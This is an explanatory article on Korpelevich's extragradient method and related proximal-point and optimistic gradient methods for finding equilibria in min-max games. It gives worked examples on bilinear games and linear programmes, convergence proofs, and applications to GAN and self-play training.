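# Extragradient and last-iterate methods for finding equilibria in games, and their use in machine-learning training

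## Games, equilibria and the failure of plain gradient steps

The extragradient method is an algorithm for finding an equilibrium, a point at which none of several competing decision-makers can do better by changing only their own choice. G. M. Korpelevich published it in 1976 to fix the ordinary gradient method, which is dependable when one party minimises a function but can fail when a second party is trying to maximise the same function. The same problem arose decades later in machine learning. Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) amounts to a game between two neural networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Programs for Go, poker and Stratego learned by playing against themselves. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that some methods for fitting language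 models to human preferences also set up a two-player game. People who train neural networks normally use the weights that training ends on, which explains the interest in last-iterate results, theorems about the point where an algorithm stops rather than the average of the points it passed through.

### Equilibrium in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other wins. Take rock-paper-scissors, with the loser of each round paying the winner one unit. A player can settle on one move or randomise among the three with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Let the first player's probabilities for rock, paper and scissors be x = (r, p, s) and the second player's y = (r', p', s'). The first player's expected loss per round is

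f(x, y) = r(p' − s') + p(s' − r') + s(r' − p').

The first player chooses x to make f small and the second chooses y to make it large, so the game is a min-max problem: minimise over x the maximum over y of f(x, y). A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x and y.

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Every move then has an expected payoff of zero, so neither player can gain by deviating. If the first player instead plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, the second player can play paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a unit per round.

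### The game operator and its properties

Gradient methods need the players' separate interests in a single object. Stack the variables into one vector z = (x, y). The game operator F is the vector of every player's loss gradient with respect to that player's own variables:

F(z) = (grad_x f, −grad_y f).

The minus sign appears because the second player's loss is −f. In rock-paper-scissors, the first three entries of F are the expected losses of rock, paper and scissors against the opponent's current mixture. If the opponent always plays rock, these entries are (0, −1, 1).

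At an equilibrium F need not be zero, because the players' choices may have limits, as probabilities do. The general condition is a variational inequality, the problem of finding an allowed point z* with

F(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z.

The inequality means that no small permitted move away from z* lowers any player's own loss. For example, when minimising the function x over x ≥ 1, the solution is x = 1, the gradient there is 1, and 1·(x − 1) is never negative. In *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems* (1976), Korpelevich relied on the fact that, when f is smooth, convex in x and concave in y, the saddle points are exactly the solutions of this inequality. (Convex functions never curve downwards, and concave functions never curve upwards.) In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Gidel, Berard and colleagues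 cast GAN training in the same form, including the common versions in which the two networks have separate losses and the game is not zero-sum. Network losses are not convex, though, so a solution is only a point where no player's gradient gives a direction of improvement, and it may not be an equilibrium.

Two more properties of F carry most of the theory. F is monotone if

(F(u) − F(v))·(u − v) ≥ 0 for all u and v.

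With a single variable this means that F never decreases, which is true of the slope of any convex function. Convex-concave min-max problems always have monotone operators. The Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast F changes:

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. For rock-paper-scissors L is √3, about 1.73. A large L means that a gradient goes out of date after a short move, and theorems about gradient methods accordingly state their permitted step sizes as multiples of 1/L.

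### Gradient descent-ascent on f(x, y) = xy

The smallest game on which the plain method fails comes from matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one pays the other a unit if the coins match and receives a unit if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities a and b, then x = 2a − 1 and y = 2b − 1 measure how far each coin is from fair, and the expected loss of the player who pays on a match is xy. Removing the limits on x and y gives the standard test problem, whose only solution is (0, 0), where both coins are fair. Its operator is F(x, y) = (y, −x). This operator is only just monotone, because the product in the definition is zero for every pair of points, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

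Gradient descent-ascent is the obvious algorithm. Each player takes a step of size η along its own gradient, so that z becomes z − ηF(z), which here means

new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

From (1, 1) with η = 0.5, the first three steps lead to (0.5, 1.5), (−0.25, 1.75) and (−1.125, 1.625). The distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.118 at each step, from 1.414 to 1.581, 1.768 and then 1.976.

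Each gradient step moves the players from (x, y) in the direction (y, −x). This vector is as long as the line from the origin to (x, y) and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of size η therefore takes the players from distance d to distance d√(1 + η²). With η = 0.5, the distance grows by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.118, at every step. Gidel and colleagues prove the equivalent result that the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. A smaller step size brings the factor closer to 1, but it always stays above 1.

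| Step size η | Growth in distance per step | Steps until the distance doubles | Growth over one full turn round the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 7 | 4.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 140 | 1.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.00005 | 13,864 | 1.03 |

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a circle, because x² + y² stays constant. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) shows that the method fails on xy for all constant step sizes, for all schedules of non-negative steps (even if the steps shrink over time or differ between the players), and for all schedules that give both players the same step. Making it converge by choice of step sizes alone therefore requires some negative steps, which move a player backwards. The failure also extends to every bilinear problem f = xᵀBy with a non-zero matrix B. Linear programming and matrix games such as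 rock-paper-scissors both reduce to bilinear saddle problems with limits on the variables. For these, Korpelevich had already observed that the gradient method "never converges for any length of step", apart from degenerate cases.

Gidel and colleagues prove that when the players move in turn, so that the second responds to the first player's new position, the iterates stay bounded but still do not converge. In the example above, alternating steps keep x² + y² − 0.5xy fixed at 1.5, so the iterates stay on an ellipse and never come closer than about 1.1 to the solution.

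### Rotation

This does not happen when a single function is minimised. If xy is replaced by ½(x² + y²), minimised over both variables, the operator becomes F(x, y) = (x, y), which points straight away from the solution. The same start and step size now lead from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). More generally, a path that follows the negative gradient of one function always goes downhill, so it cannot return to a point it has left.

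The difference can be stated precisely using the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of F. Any square matrix splits uniquely into a symmetric part ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part ½(J − Jᵀ). If F is the gradient of one smooth function, J contains that function's second derivatives, and because the order of differentiation does not matter, the antisymmetric part is zero. The converse also holds on any region without holes, as *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) sets out: if the antisymmetric part is zero throughout, F is the gradient of some function. For xy, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its symmetric part is zero. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) call games whose Jacobian is purely antisymmetric Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics, because their dynamics conserve a quantity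 that behaves like energy. For xy this quantity is ½(x² + y²), which is why the small-step path is a circle. Most games have both parts, and the outcome depends on how much of each there is.

### When plain steps do converge

Gradient descent-ascent converges despite the rotation if f has enough curvature. A function is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if it remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖x‖², which means that its curvature is at least μ in every direction. A function is strongly concave if its negative is strongly convex. When f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, gradient descent-ascent with a small enough step converges linearly to the unique equilibrium, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

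Adding curvature to the toy problem can make plain gradient steps converge, but when the curvature is weak the steps must be small and progress is slow. Let f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y². One step now multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √((1 − ημ)² + η²). With μ = 1 and η = 0.5 the factor is 0.707, and the first step goes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). With μ = 0.1 the same step size gives a factor of 1.07, and the iterates diverge again. They converge only for η below 0.198, and even the best step size, about 0.099, reduces the distance by half a per cent per step. Zamani, Abbaszadehpeivasti and de Klerk (2022), in *Convergence rate analysis of the gradient descent-ascent method*, prove a bound of this kind for the whole strongly convex-concave class. For the toy problem with μ = 0.1, their result gives the same step-size limit of 0.198.

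The slowdown depends on the ratio of coupling to curvature. In *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) prove matching upper and lower bounds in which the number of simultaneous steps grows with the square of that ratio. Once the coupling dominates, halving the curvature at fixed coupling roughly quadruples the number of steps.

Curvature for both players is sufficient for convergence, but close to an equilibrium less is often enough. *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (2023) treats a quadratic game as a set of planes in which the path rotates, and shows that the path spirals inwards if each plane has some overlap with a direction of positive curvature. In the game ½x² + xy, for example, only the first player's loss is curved. Gradient descent-ascent with η = 0.5 still multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by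 0.866 per step on average, because the rotation keeps moving the second player's error to the first player, whose curvature damps it.

### Measuring progress, and the point that counts

In minimisation, the loss measures training progress, but a game has no single number that does this. Letcher and colleagues point out that the losses of a GAN's two networks are a poor guide to the quality of its images, so researchers use other metrics.

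The gap is the most that the players could gain by deviating from a point, summed over players. For a two-player zero-sum game it equals

(maximum over y' of f(x, y')) − (minimum over x' of f(x', y)),

which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, with the first player at (½, ¼, ¼) and the second at thirds, it is ¼. In games solved by self-play, where the learner trains against itself, researchers measure the gap as exploitability. On the unbounded xy problem the gap is useless: at (1, 1) the second player could choose y as large as it liked, so the gap is infinite.

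The residual, ‖F(z)‖, avoids this. On xy it equals the distance from the solution. With constraints it needs adjusting, since F may be far from zero at the solution, as when minimising x over x ≥ 1. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, discard the part of F that pushes against the boundary and measure what remains. They show that when this adjusted residual is small, the gap is also small, so long as the players may deviate only by a limited distance. Some papers state rates for the residual and others for its square, and a 1/T rate for the square is a 1/√T rate for the residual.

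Convergence can also be measured at different points. After T steps, the last iterate is the final point, the average iterate is the mean of all the points visited, and the best iterate is the visited point with the smallest gap or residual. A guarantee for the last iterate implies one for the best iterate, but the reverse does not hold (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025, *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*). Finding the best iterate also requires evaluating every point. The residual takes little extra computation once the gradient is known, whereas exploitability requires computing an optimal opponent at each point.

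A player's average strategy can be close to equilibrium even when the strategies actually played are easy to exploit. Suppose someone plays only rock for a hundred rounds, then only paper for a hundred, then only scissors for a hundred. The average strategy is a third of each, which is an equilibrium strategy, yet an opponent who knows the current phase wins every round. Many standard learning algorithms cycle in roughly this way while their averages converge. Averaging works for mixed strategies because the payoff is linear in the probabilities, so playing the average strategy gives the same expected payoff as picking one of the past strategies at random and playing that. Averaging also requires play to stay bounded. For simultaneous gradient steps on the unbounded xy problem, Gidel and colleagues show that the average diverges too.

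The averaging argument fails for neural networks because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (−1, −1), but the average of these weights is (0, 0), which gives zero output for every input. No theorem guarantees that the average of a training run's weights performs as well as the average of its past behaviour, and Shugart and Altschuler call averaged GANs "nonsensical models". Gidel and colleagues tried averaging on GANs, and a running average of recent, similar weights can help in practice, but the support for this is experimental.

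The mathematically sound alternative is to keep every past network and draw one at random whenever the system has to act. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with seven billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, and ten thousand copies take 140 terabytes. The mixture would also still include the weak players from early in training, a drawback that *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes for average strategies in general. So people normally deploy the last iterate, or something close to it.

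## The extragradient step

Korpelevich's paper appeared in *Ekonomika i matematicheskie metody*, a Soviet journal of mathematical economics, and most of its saddle points come from linear programming. A small example shows how. A buyer needs one unit of a good and can get it from two suppliers, who charge 1 and 2 per unit. With x₁ and x₂ as the amounts bought, the buyer minimises x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, where neither amount can be negative. A linear programme is any problem of this kind, with a linear cost and linear constraints. The Lagrange function replaces the constraint with a price y ≥ 0 on the shortfall:

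f(x₁, x₂, y) = x₁ + 2x₂ + y(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The buyer minimises this over x₁ and x₂, and an imaginary second player maximises it over y. The saddle point is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, y = 1, so the buyer takes everything from the cheaper supplier, and an extra unit would cost 1. Matrix games fit the same form, with every unit cost and requirement set to one.

Gradient descent-ascent on a Lagrange function resembles a market. Uzawa, in *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter of a book with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, treats the multipliers as prices that rise when demand exceeds supply, fall when supply exceeds demand and never go below zero. But the price and the quantity can oscillate. A shortage raises the price, the buyer cuts back too much, and the resulting glut lowers the price again. Beznosikov, Polyak and colleagues, in *Smooth monotone stochastic variational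 inequalities and saddle point problems*, note that the first convergence claims for gradient methods of this type on saddle-point problems were wrong.

Korpelevich knew of convergence proofs for functions with strong curvature or a weaker "stability" property, but the Lagrange functions of convex programmes generally have neither. Other Soviet researchers had dealt with this by altering the Lagrange function while keeping its saddle point, but Korpelevich changed the method instead. In the new method, each player responds to the other's predicted next position, so the buyer reacts to the price that the current shortage is about to produce.

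Korpelevich credits earlier work with the idea of using extrapolated "prices" to stabilise the gradient method. The English translation cites a chapter of a work, but its reference list gives that work as a 1963 journal article. Korpelevich probably meant the item listed just above it, the book by Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa. Tran-Dinh (2023), in *Sublinear Convergence Rates of Extragradient-Type Methods*, also credits A. S. Antipin with introducing the extragradient method.

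### The update

Let z be the current point, w the trial point and z⁺ the next point. One step of the extragradient method is

w = P(z − ηF(z)),

z⁺ = P(z − ηF(w)).

Here P(u), the projection of u, is the allowed point nearest to u. If the variables only have to be non-negative, P replaces every negative entry with zero. If they have no limits, P changes nothing. Both lines start from z, and the players use w only to compute the gradient for the second step. Taking two ordinary gradient steps in a row would be a different method, which diverges on xy.

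On f(x, y) = xy, where F(x, y) = (y, −x), take η = 0.5 and start from (1, 1) as before. The gradient step leads to the trial point (0.5, 1.5), where F is (1.5, −0.5). Going back to (1, 1) and moving with that gradient gives

(1 − 0.5 × 1.5, 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = (0.25, 1.25).

The squared distance from the solution falls from 2 to 1.625, a factor of 0.8125. The next step leads to (−0.4375, 1.0625) and reduces the squared distance by the same factor.

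Beznosikov and colleagues explain this geometrically. The plain step is at right angles to the line back to the solution. At the trial point the players have already turned a little further round the circle, so the direction of movement there, applied from the original point, points partly inwards. From (1, 1) the plain direction is (−1, 1), while the trial point's direction is (−1.5, 0.5), which has a component towards the origin. The method also approximates the proximal point method, in which the players use the gradient at the point where they will end up.

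For any step size, the new point on xy is (1 − η²)z − ηF(z). The two parts are at right angles and F(z) is as long as z, so the squared distance changes by the factor

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

| Step size η | Change in squared distance | Change in distance | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.901 | 7 |
| 0.707 | 0.75 | 0.866 | 5 |
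| 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.920 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.254 | 1.120 | never |

At η = 1, the method moves from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and then cycles around the corners of a square. Above 1, it diverges. This game's Lipschitz constant L is 1, so the limit on the step size is 1/L.

### Why the iterates converge

Korpelevich's main theorem assumes that the allowed set is closed and convex, that F is monotone with Lipschitz constant L, and that at least one solution exists. Under these assumptions, the points z converge to a solution if 0 < η < 1/L. Korpelevich proves this for saddle points and notes that the proof never uses the two-player structure, so the result holds for variational inequalities in general.

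The proof rests on one inequality, which holds at every step and for every solution z*:

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖z − w‖².

So the squared distance to the solution falls by at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of the trial step.

The first ingredient is a property of projections. If v is an allowed point, then

(u − P(u))·(v − P(u)) ≤ 0,

which means that the lines from P(u) to u and from P(u) to v meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short move from P(u) towards v would bring us closer to u, and P(u) would not be the nearest allowed point. Expanding the squares turns this into

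‖v − P(u)‖² ≤ ‖v − u‖² − ‖u − P(u)‖².

Now let u be z − ηF(w), whose projection is z⁺, and let v be z*. The terms in η² cancel, leaving

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ‖z − z⁺‖² + 2ηF(w)·(z* − z⁺).

The last term still contains the unknown solution, and monotonicity removes it. Because F is monotone and z* solves the variational inequality,

F(w)·(w − z*) ≥ F(z*)·(w − z*) ≥ 0.

Replacing z* with w in the last term can therefore only make it larger, so the bound still holds with F(w)·(w − z⁺) there. Next, write z − z⁺ as (z − w) + (w − z⁺) and expand its square:

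‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ‖z − w‖² − ‖w − z⁺‖² + 2(z − ηF(w) − w)·(z⁺ − w).

Only the final product can do harm. If it contained F(z) instead of F(w), it could not be positive, because w is the projection of z − ηF(z) and z⁺ is an allowed point. The product is therefore no larger than the error from swapping one gradient for the other, which is η(F(z) − F(w))·(z⁺ − w). By the Lipschitz bound this error is at most ηL‖z − w‖‖z⁺ − w‖. Since 2pq ≤ p² + q² for any two numbers, twice the error is at most

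η²L²‖z − w‖² + ‖z⁺ − w‖².

The second of these terms cancels −‖w − z⁺‖², and the first combines with −‖z − w‖² to give the inequality.

For the game f(x, y) = xy, the inequality holds with equality. Starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.5, the trial step has squared length 0.5, and the full extragradient step reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium from 2 to 2 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.625.

The inequality implies that the iterates converge to a solution. The distance to any solution never increases, so the iterates are bounded and some subsequence converges. The total reduction in squared distance cannot exceed its starting value, so the squared lengths of the trial steps have a finite sum and the trial steps shrink to zero. A projected gradient step from the subsequence's limit therefore does not move, and by the projection property the limit solves the variational inequality. Since the limit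 is a solution, the distance to it never increases. That distance also becomes arbitrarily small along the subsequence, so the whole sequence converges to the limit. This proves convergence of the last iterate, without averaging, but gives no rate for general monotone problems, for which rates were proved much later.

### What the assumptions do

The proof uses monotonicity only once, for the pair w and z*, to ensure that the direction −F(w) never points away from the solution z* from the trial point w. The Lipschitz bound ensures that the gradient at w is still relevant at z, which is a short distance away. If there is no solution, the average of the trial points diverges to infinity, as Yu (2022) proves in the lecture notes *Extragradient*.

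The inequality also depends on how the variables are constrained. Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025), in *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*, prove it with the same bound on η when a convex penalty replaces the hard constraints. They also show that it can fail when the projection is replaced by a more general implicit step, which goes from u to the point p with p + ηT(p) = u for some monotone operator T. Projection is a special case of this step. Their counterexample has F(x, y) = (9y, −9x) and T(x, y) = (−4y, 4x). Both are monotone, and their sum is five times the operator of the xy game. With η = 0.1, which is below 1/L = 1/9, the distance from the solution grows by 13 per cent at every step. The proof needs a property of projections that the implicit step of T lacks, because T is itself a rotation.

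The restriction η < 1/L keeps the factor 1 − η²L² positive. At η = 1/L the inequality no longer guarantees progress, and the table shows that on xy there is none. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, derive exact convergence conditions for bilinear games with unconstrained variables. When the two steps have equal length, their condition is ησ < 1 for every singular value σ of the payoff matrix. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is L, so the condition is equivalent to η < 1/L, and no larger general limit on η is possible.

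In practice L is often unknown. Yu describes a remedy that E. N. Khobotov published in 1987. The proof uses L only to compare F(z) with F(w), and both are available during the step. The method tries a step size, computes w, and accepts the step if

η ≤ δ‖z − w‖ / ‖F(z) − F(w)‖

for some fixed δ below 1. Otherwise it halves η and tries again. On xy the ratio of the two lengths is always 1, so with δ = 0.9 and a first attempt of 2 the search rejects 2 and 1 and accepts 0.5. Each rejection costs another gradient and another projection.

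### Linear programmes and geometric convergence

Korpelevich proves a stronger result for bilinear problems, in which a matrix A couples the players. If the problem has a unique saddle point among the non-negative x and y, and η < 1/‖A‖, then the distance to the solution eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector.

The first half of the argument shows that the method settles which variables are zero at the solution after finitely many steps. The supplier problem shows the mechanism. Its operator is

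F(x₁, x₂, y) = (1 − y, 2 − y, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At the solution y = 1, so the second entry is 1, meaning that the more expensive supplier costs one unit more than the good is worth. Each step near the solution therefore lowers x₂ by about η. If we start at (0, 1, 1), with everything bought from the more expensive supplier at a price of 1, and take η = 0.5, then x₂ goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0 over the next five steps, while the price rises to about 1.81 and then falls to 1.48. After that the price never reaches 2 again, so the projection keeps x₂ at zero.

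Korpelevich's general proof works the same way. Uniqueness implies that, at the solution, the gradient step pushes every zero variable strictly below zero before the projection returns it. The main theorem guarantees convergence, so from some step onwards all the points are close enough to the solution for these pushes to stay above a fixed size. The variables that should be zero then reach zero in finitely many steps and remain there, while the others stay positive and are no longer affected by the projection. Uzawa had used a similar argument for a gradient method on prices. When the objective is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, the prices of constraints that do not bind reach zero in finitely many steps.

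What remains is a smaller problem without limits, whose matrix B consists of the rows and columns of A that are active at the solution. Uniqueness makes B square and invertible. The trial step now has length η‖F(z)‖, and F(z) is at least ‖z − z*‖/‖B⁻¹‖ long, because 1/‖B⁻¹‖ is the smallest factor by which B stretches a vector. Putting this into the main inequality gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ q‖z − z*‖², with q = 1 − η²(1 − η²‖A‖²)/‖B⁻¹‖².

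The best step size is η = 1/(√2‖A‖), and then

q = 1 − 1/(4‖B⁻¹‖²‖A‖²).

In the xy game both norms are 1, so q = 3/4 at η = 0.707, as in the table. In the supplier problem ‖A‖ = √2 and B is the single number 1, so the best step is 0.5 and the guaranteed ratio is 7/8. Once x₂ is zero, the remaining two variables rotate as in the xy game, and the actual ratio is 0.8125.

The guarantee weakens quickly when B stretches some directions much more than others. Suppose B = A and the largest stretch is ten times the smallest. Then q = 0.9975, and the bound guarantees only that the distance halves within 554 steps. By direct calculation, halving it in the slowest direction takes 278 steps at the same step size, and 141 if η is raised almost to 1/L. Zhang and Yu let the trial step and the real step differ in length. For badly conditioned bilinear games, they find that a long trial step followed by a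 very short real step is about four times as fast as the best equal steps.

Korpelevich also proposed stopping the method once it is known which variables are zero. The others then satisfy two systems of linear equations, which any exact solver can solve. In the supplier problem, these are y = 1 and x₁ = 1. Korpelevich suggested using conjugate gradients, which need at most twice as many steps as B has rows. Together, the two stages solve a linear programme in finitely many steps. However, the proof gives no bound on the length of the first stage, because that depends on how small the pushes are, and the user has no certificate that the set of zeros is final.

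A second proposal applies to large programmes made of separate blocks, such as several factories that share a few resources. Each shared resource has a price, and each factory can take its own trial and real steps, projecting only onto its own constraints. The factories affect one another only through the prices, which respond to the total use of each resource.

### Where the second gradient pays

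Korpelevich was clear that the extragradient method does not help with ordinary minimisation. For a convex function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, gradient descent converges for any step size η below 2/L, while the extragradient theorem requires η below 1/L. Yu gives the same warning in the lecture notes, since the rate is essentially the same and each step takes twice as much computation. On ½x², gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step, while an extragradient step multiplies x by 1 − η + η², which is never less than 3/4. Korpelevich also saw no advantage for fixed-point equations z = S(z), where S never increases the distance between two points, because a damped version of simple iteration already converges for a wider range of step sizes.

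The extragradient convergence theorem requires the joint operator to be monotone. Many games do not meet this condition, so the theorem does not support Korpelevich's claim that, for games with several players, the method "generally converges for an arbitrary game".

Each extragradient step takes two gradients and two projections, which Tran-Dinh describes as twice the computation of a gradient step. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the game rotates. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2019) proves that extragradient can be much faster than the gradient method in games, unlike in convex minimisation. In the earlier example, (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y², with μ = 1 and η = 0.5, one extragradient step halves the distance to the solution, and so do two plain gradient steps, which also use two gradients. With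 μ = 0.1, the plain method needs 140 gradients to halve the distance even with its best step size, while extragradient with η = 0.5 needs eight gradients, or four steps.

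## Other ways to stop gradient steps from cycling

Extragradient needs a second gradient in every step to stay stable. Other methods stop the cycling by solving an equation, reusing an old gradient, damping the motion or moving one player backwards for a round. These methods can be compared on the game f(x, y) = xy, where extragradient with η = 0.5 multiplies the distance to the solution by 0.901 per step.

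### The proximal point method

Gradient descent-ascent moves the players along the gradient at the point they are leaving. The proximal point method uses the gradient at the point they are about to reach:

z⁺ = z − ηF(z⁺).

The unknown z⁺ appears on both sides, so every step requires solving an equation. On xy the solution is

z⁺ = (z − ηF(z)) / (1 + η²),

which is the plain gradient step shrunk towards the origin. From (1, 1) with η = 0.5, the plain step leads to (0.5, 1.5), and dividing by 1.25 gives (0.4, 1.2). The distance falls from 1.414 to 1.265, a factor of 0.894.

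The convergence proof is much shorter than the one for extragradient. Without constraints F(z*) = 0, and the update says that z − z* = (z⁺ − z*) + ηF(z⁺). Squaring both sides gives

‖z − z*‖² = ‖z⁺ − z*‖² + 2ηF(z⁺)·(z⁺ − z*) + η²‖F(z⁺)‖².

If F is monotone, the middle term on the right cannot be negative, so the squared distance falls by at least η²‖F(z⁺)‖². This bound doesn't depend on the Lipschitz constant, so the step size has no upper limit. On xy, one step of size 10 cuts the distance to about a tenth of what it was.

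The cost lies in solving the equation. Martinet introduced the method in 1970 and Rockafellar studied it in 1976, according to *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019). As Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, set out, the new point is the saddle point of a modified game,

f(x', y') + ‖x' − x‖²/(2η) − ‖y' − y‖²/(2η).

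The penalties for moving give each player curvature of at least 1/η, so this game is easier to solve than the original. But solving it may still take many gradient steps, and the players would have to repeat this every round.

### Extragradient as an approximation

One way to solve z⁺ = z − ηF(z⁺) with little computation is to guess z⁺, substitute the guess into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Starting with z as the guess gives z − ηF(z), the trial point w of extragradient. Substituting w gives z − ηF(w), the full extragradient step. On xy with η = 0.5, these two points are 0.316 and 0.158 from the true proximal point (0.4, 1.2), and another substitution would halve the error again. In general, each substitution multiplies the error by at most ηL, so the process is guaranteed to converge when η is below 1/L, the same limit as in Korpelevich's theorem.

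Mokhtari and colleagues show that for any smooth f, the difference between the extragradient update and the proximal point update shrinks faster than η². Gradient descent-ascent is a cruder approximation. For f(x, y) = xy, starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent-ascent ends 0.014 away from the proximal point update, while one step of extragradient ends 0.0014 away.

Mokhtari and colleagues treat extragradient and optimistic gradient as approximations of the proximal point method, and from this derive linear convergence on strongly convex-concave games and on bilinear games with an invertible matrix. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* extends the argument to general smooth convex-concave games, with a guarantee for the average iterate. This approach helps explain why the methods converge, but is less useful for predicting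 the largest step size that works. For bilinear games, the proof uses a step of about 0.35/L for extragradient, although every step below 1/L converges.

### The optimistic method

L. D. Popov published a method in 1980 that needs only one new gradient per round. It keeps the two-line form of extragradient, but takes the trial step along the gradient left over from the previous trial point:

w⁺ = z − ηF(w),

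z⁺ = z − ηF(w⁺).

The players computed F(w) in the previous round, so only F(w⁺) is new. Eliminating z gives the form that most machine-learning papers use:

w⁺ = w − 2ηF(w) + ηF(previous w).

The optimistic gradient method adds a correction, −η(F(w) − F(previous w)), to the plain gradient step. It is called "optimistic" because the correction assumes that the gradient will change again as it just did.

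On xy with η = 0.5 and both points starting at (1, 1), the first round is the same as an extragradient step and leads to z = (0.25, 1.25). The second moves the trial point to (−0.5, 1.5) and z to (−0.5, 1). After five rounds and six gradients, z is 0.64 from the solution. Extragradient spends six gradients on three steps and is then still 1.04 away. For step sizes up to a half, the optimistic method's long-run factor per round is

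√((1 + √(1 − 4η²)) / 2),

which is 0.995 at η = 0.1 and 0.707 at η = 0.5. For small steps it therefore matches extragradient at half the cost. In exchange, the step-size limit on xy drops from 1 to 1/√3, or about 0.577.

Mokhtari and colleagues show that this method also approximates the proximal point step with an error that shrinks faster than η². Their proof for bilinear games assumes a step size of 1/(40L), far smaller than the calculation on xy allows.

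### Where the two approximations part

If both methods imitate the proximal point method, one might expect them to inherit its properties. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2022), in *Extragradient Method*, tested this by writing each method as gradient descent on a modified operator G, so that z⁺ = z − ηG(z). For the proximal point method G(z) is F(z⁺), and for extragradient it is F(z − ηF(z)). An operator is cocoercive with constant ℓ if

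‖G(u) − G(v)‖² ≤ ℓ(G(u) − G(v))·(u − v) for all u and v.

With steps of size up to 2/ℓ along such an operator, the distance between two runs never increases, and a convergence rate for the last iterate can be proved in a few lines.

The proximal point operator is cocoercive whenever F is monotone. The extragradient operator satisfies the same condition only when one of the two points being compared is a solution, so each run approaches the solution, but two runs may move apart. Gorbunov and colleagues searched for a worst case by computer and turned the result into an exact example. In it, L = 1, η = 0.5, and two points at distance 1 are 1.008 apart after one extragradient step. This increase is small, but it means the short proof fails. However, the extragradient operator is cocoercive if F is affine (linear plus a constant), as it is for xy.

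The optimistic method lacks even the weaker property. Its state consists of two points, and on games such as xy the distance of the pair from the solution can grow. In the run above, the first trial step moves from 1.414 to 1.581 away from the solution. Gorbunov and colleagues stress that these results rule out one way of proving convergence but don't show that the method fails to converge.

The methods differ much more when the game changes between rounds. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one player picks a number x and the other picks y₁ and y₂. The first player loses x(y₁ − y₂) in odd rounds and x(y₂ − y₁) in even rounds. In both, the equilibria are the points where x = 0 and y₁ = y₂. Feng and colleagues prove that the optimistic method diverges exponentially in this game for any step size.

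Only the difference between y₁ and y₂ matters, so the example behaves like xy with a sign that flips every round. The flip merely reverses the direction in which extragradient rotates, and the distance still shrinks by 0.901 per step at η = 0.5. The optimistic method takes its trial step along a gradient from the opposite game. Its growth over two rounds is the larger root m of

m² − (1 + 4η²)m + η² = 0.

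At m = 1 the left side equals −3η², which is negative, so one root always exceeds 1. The growth factor over two rounds is 1.87 at η = 0.5 and 1.03 at η = 0.1.

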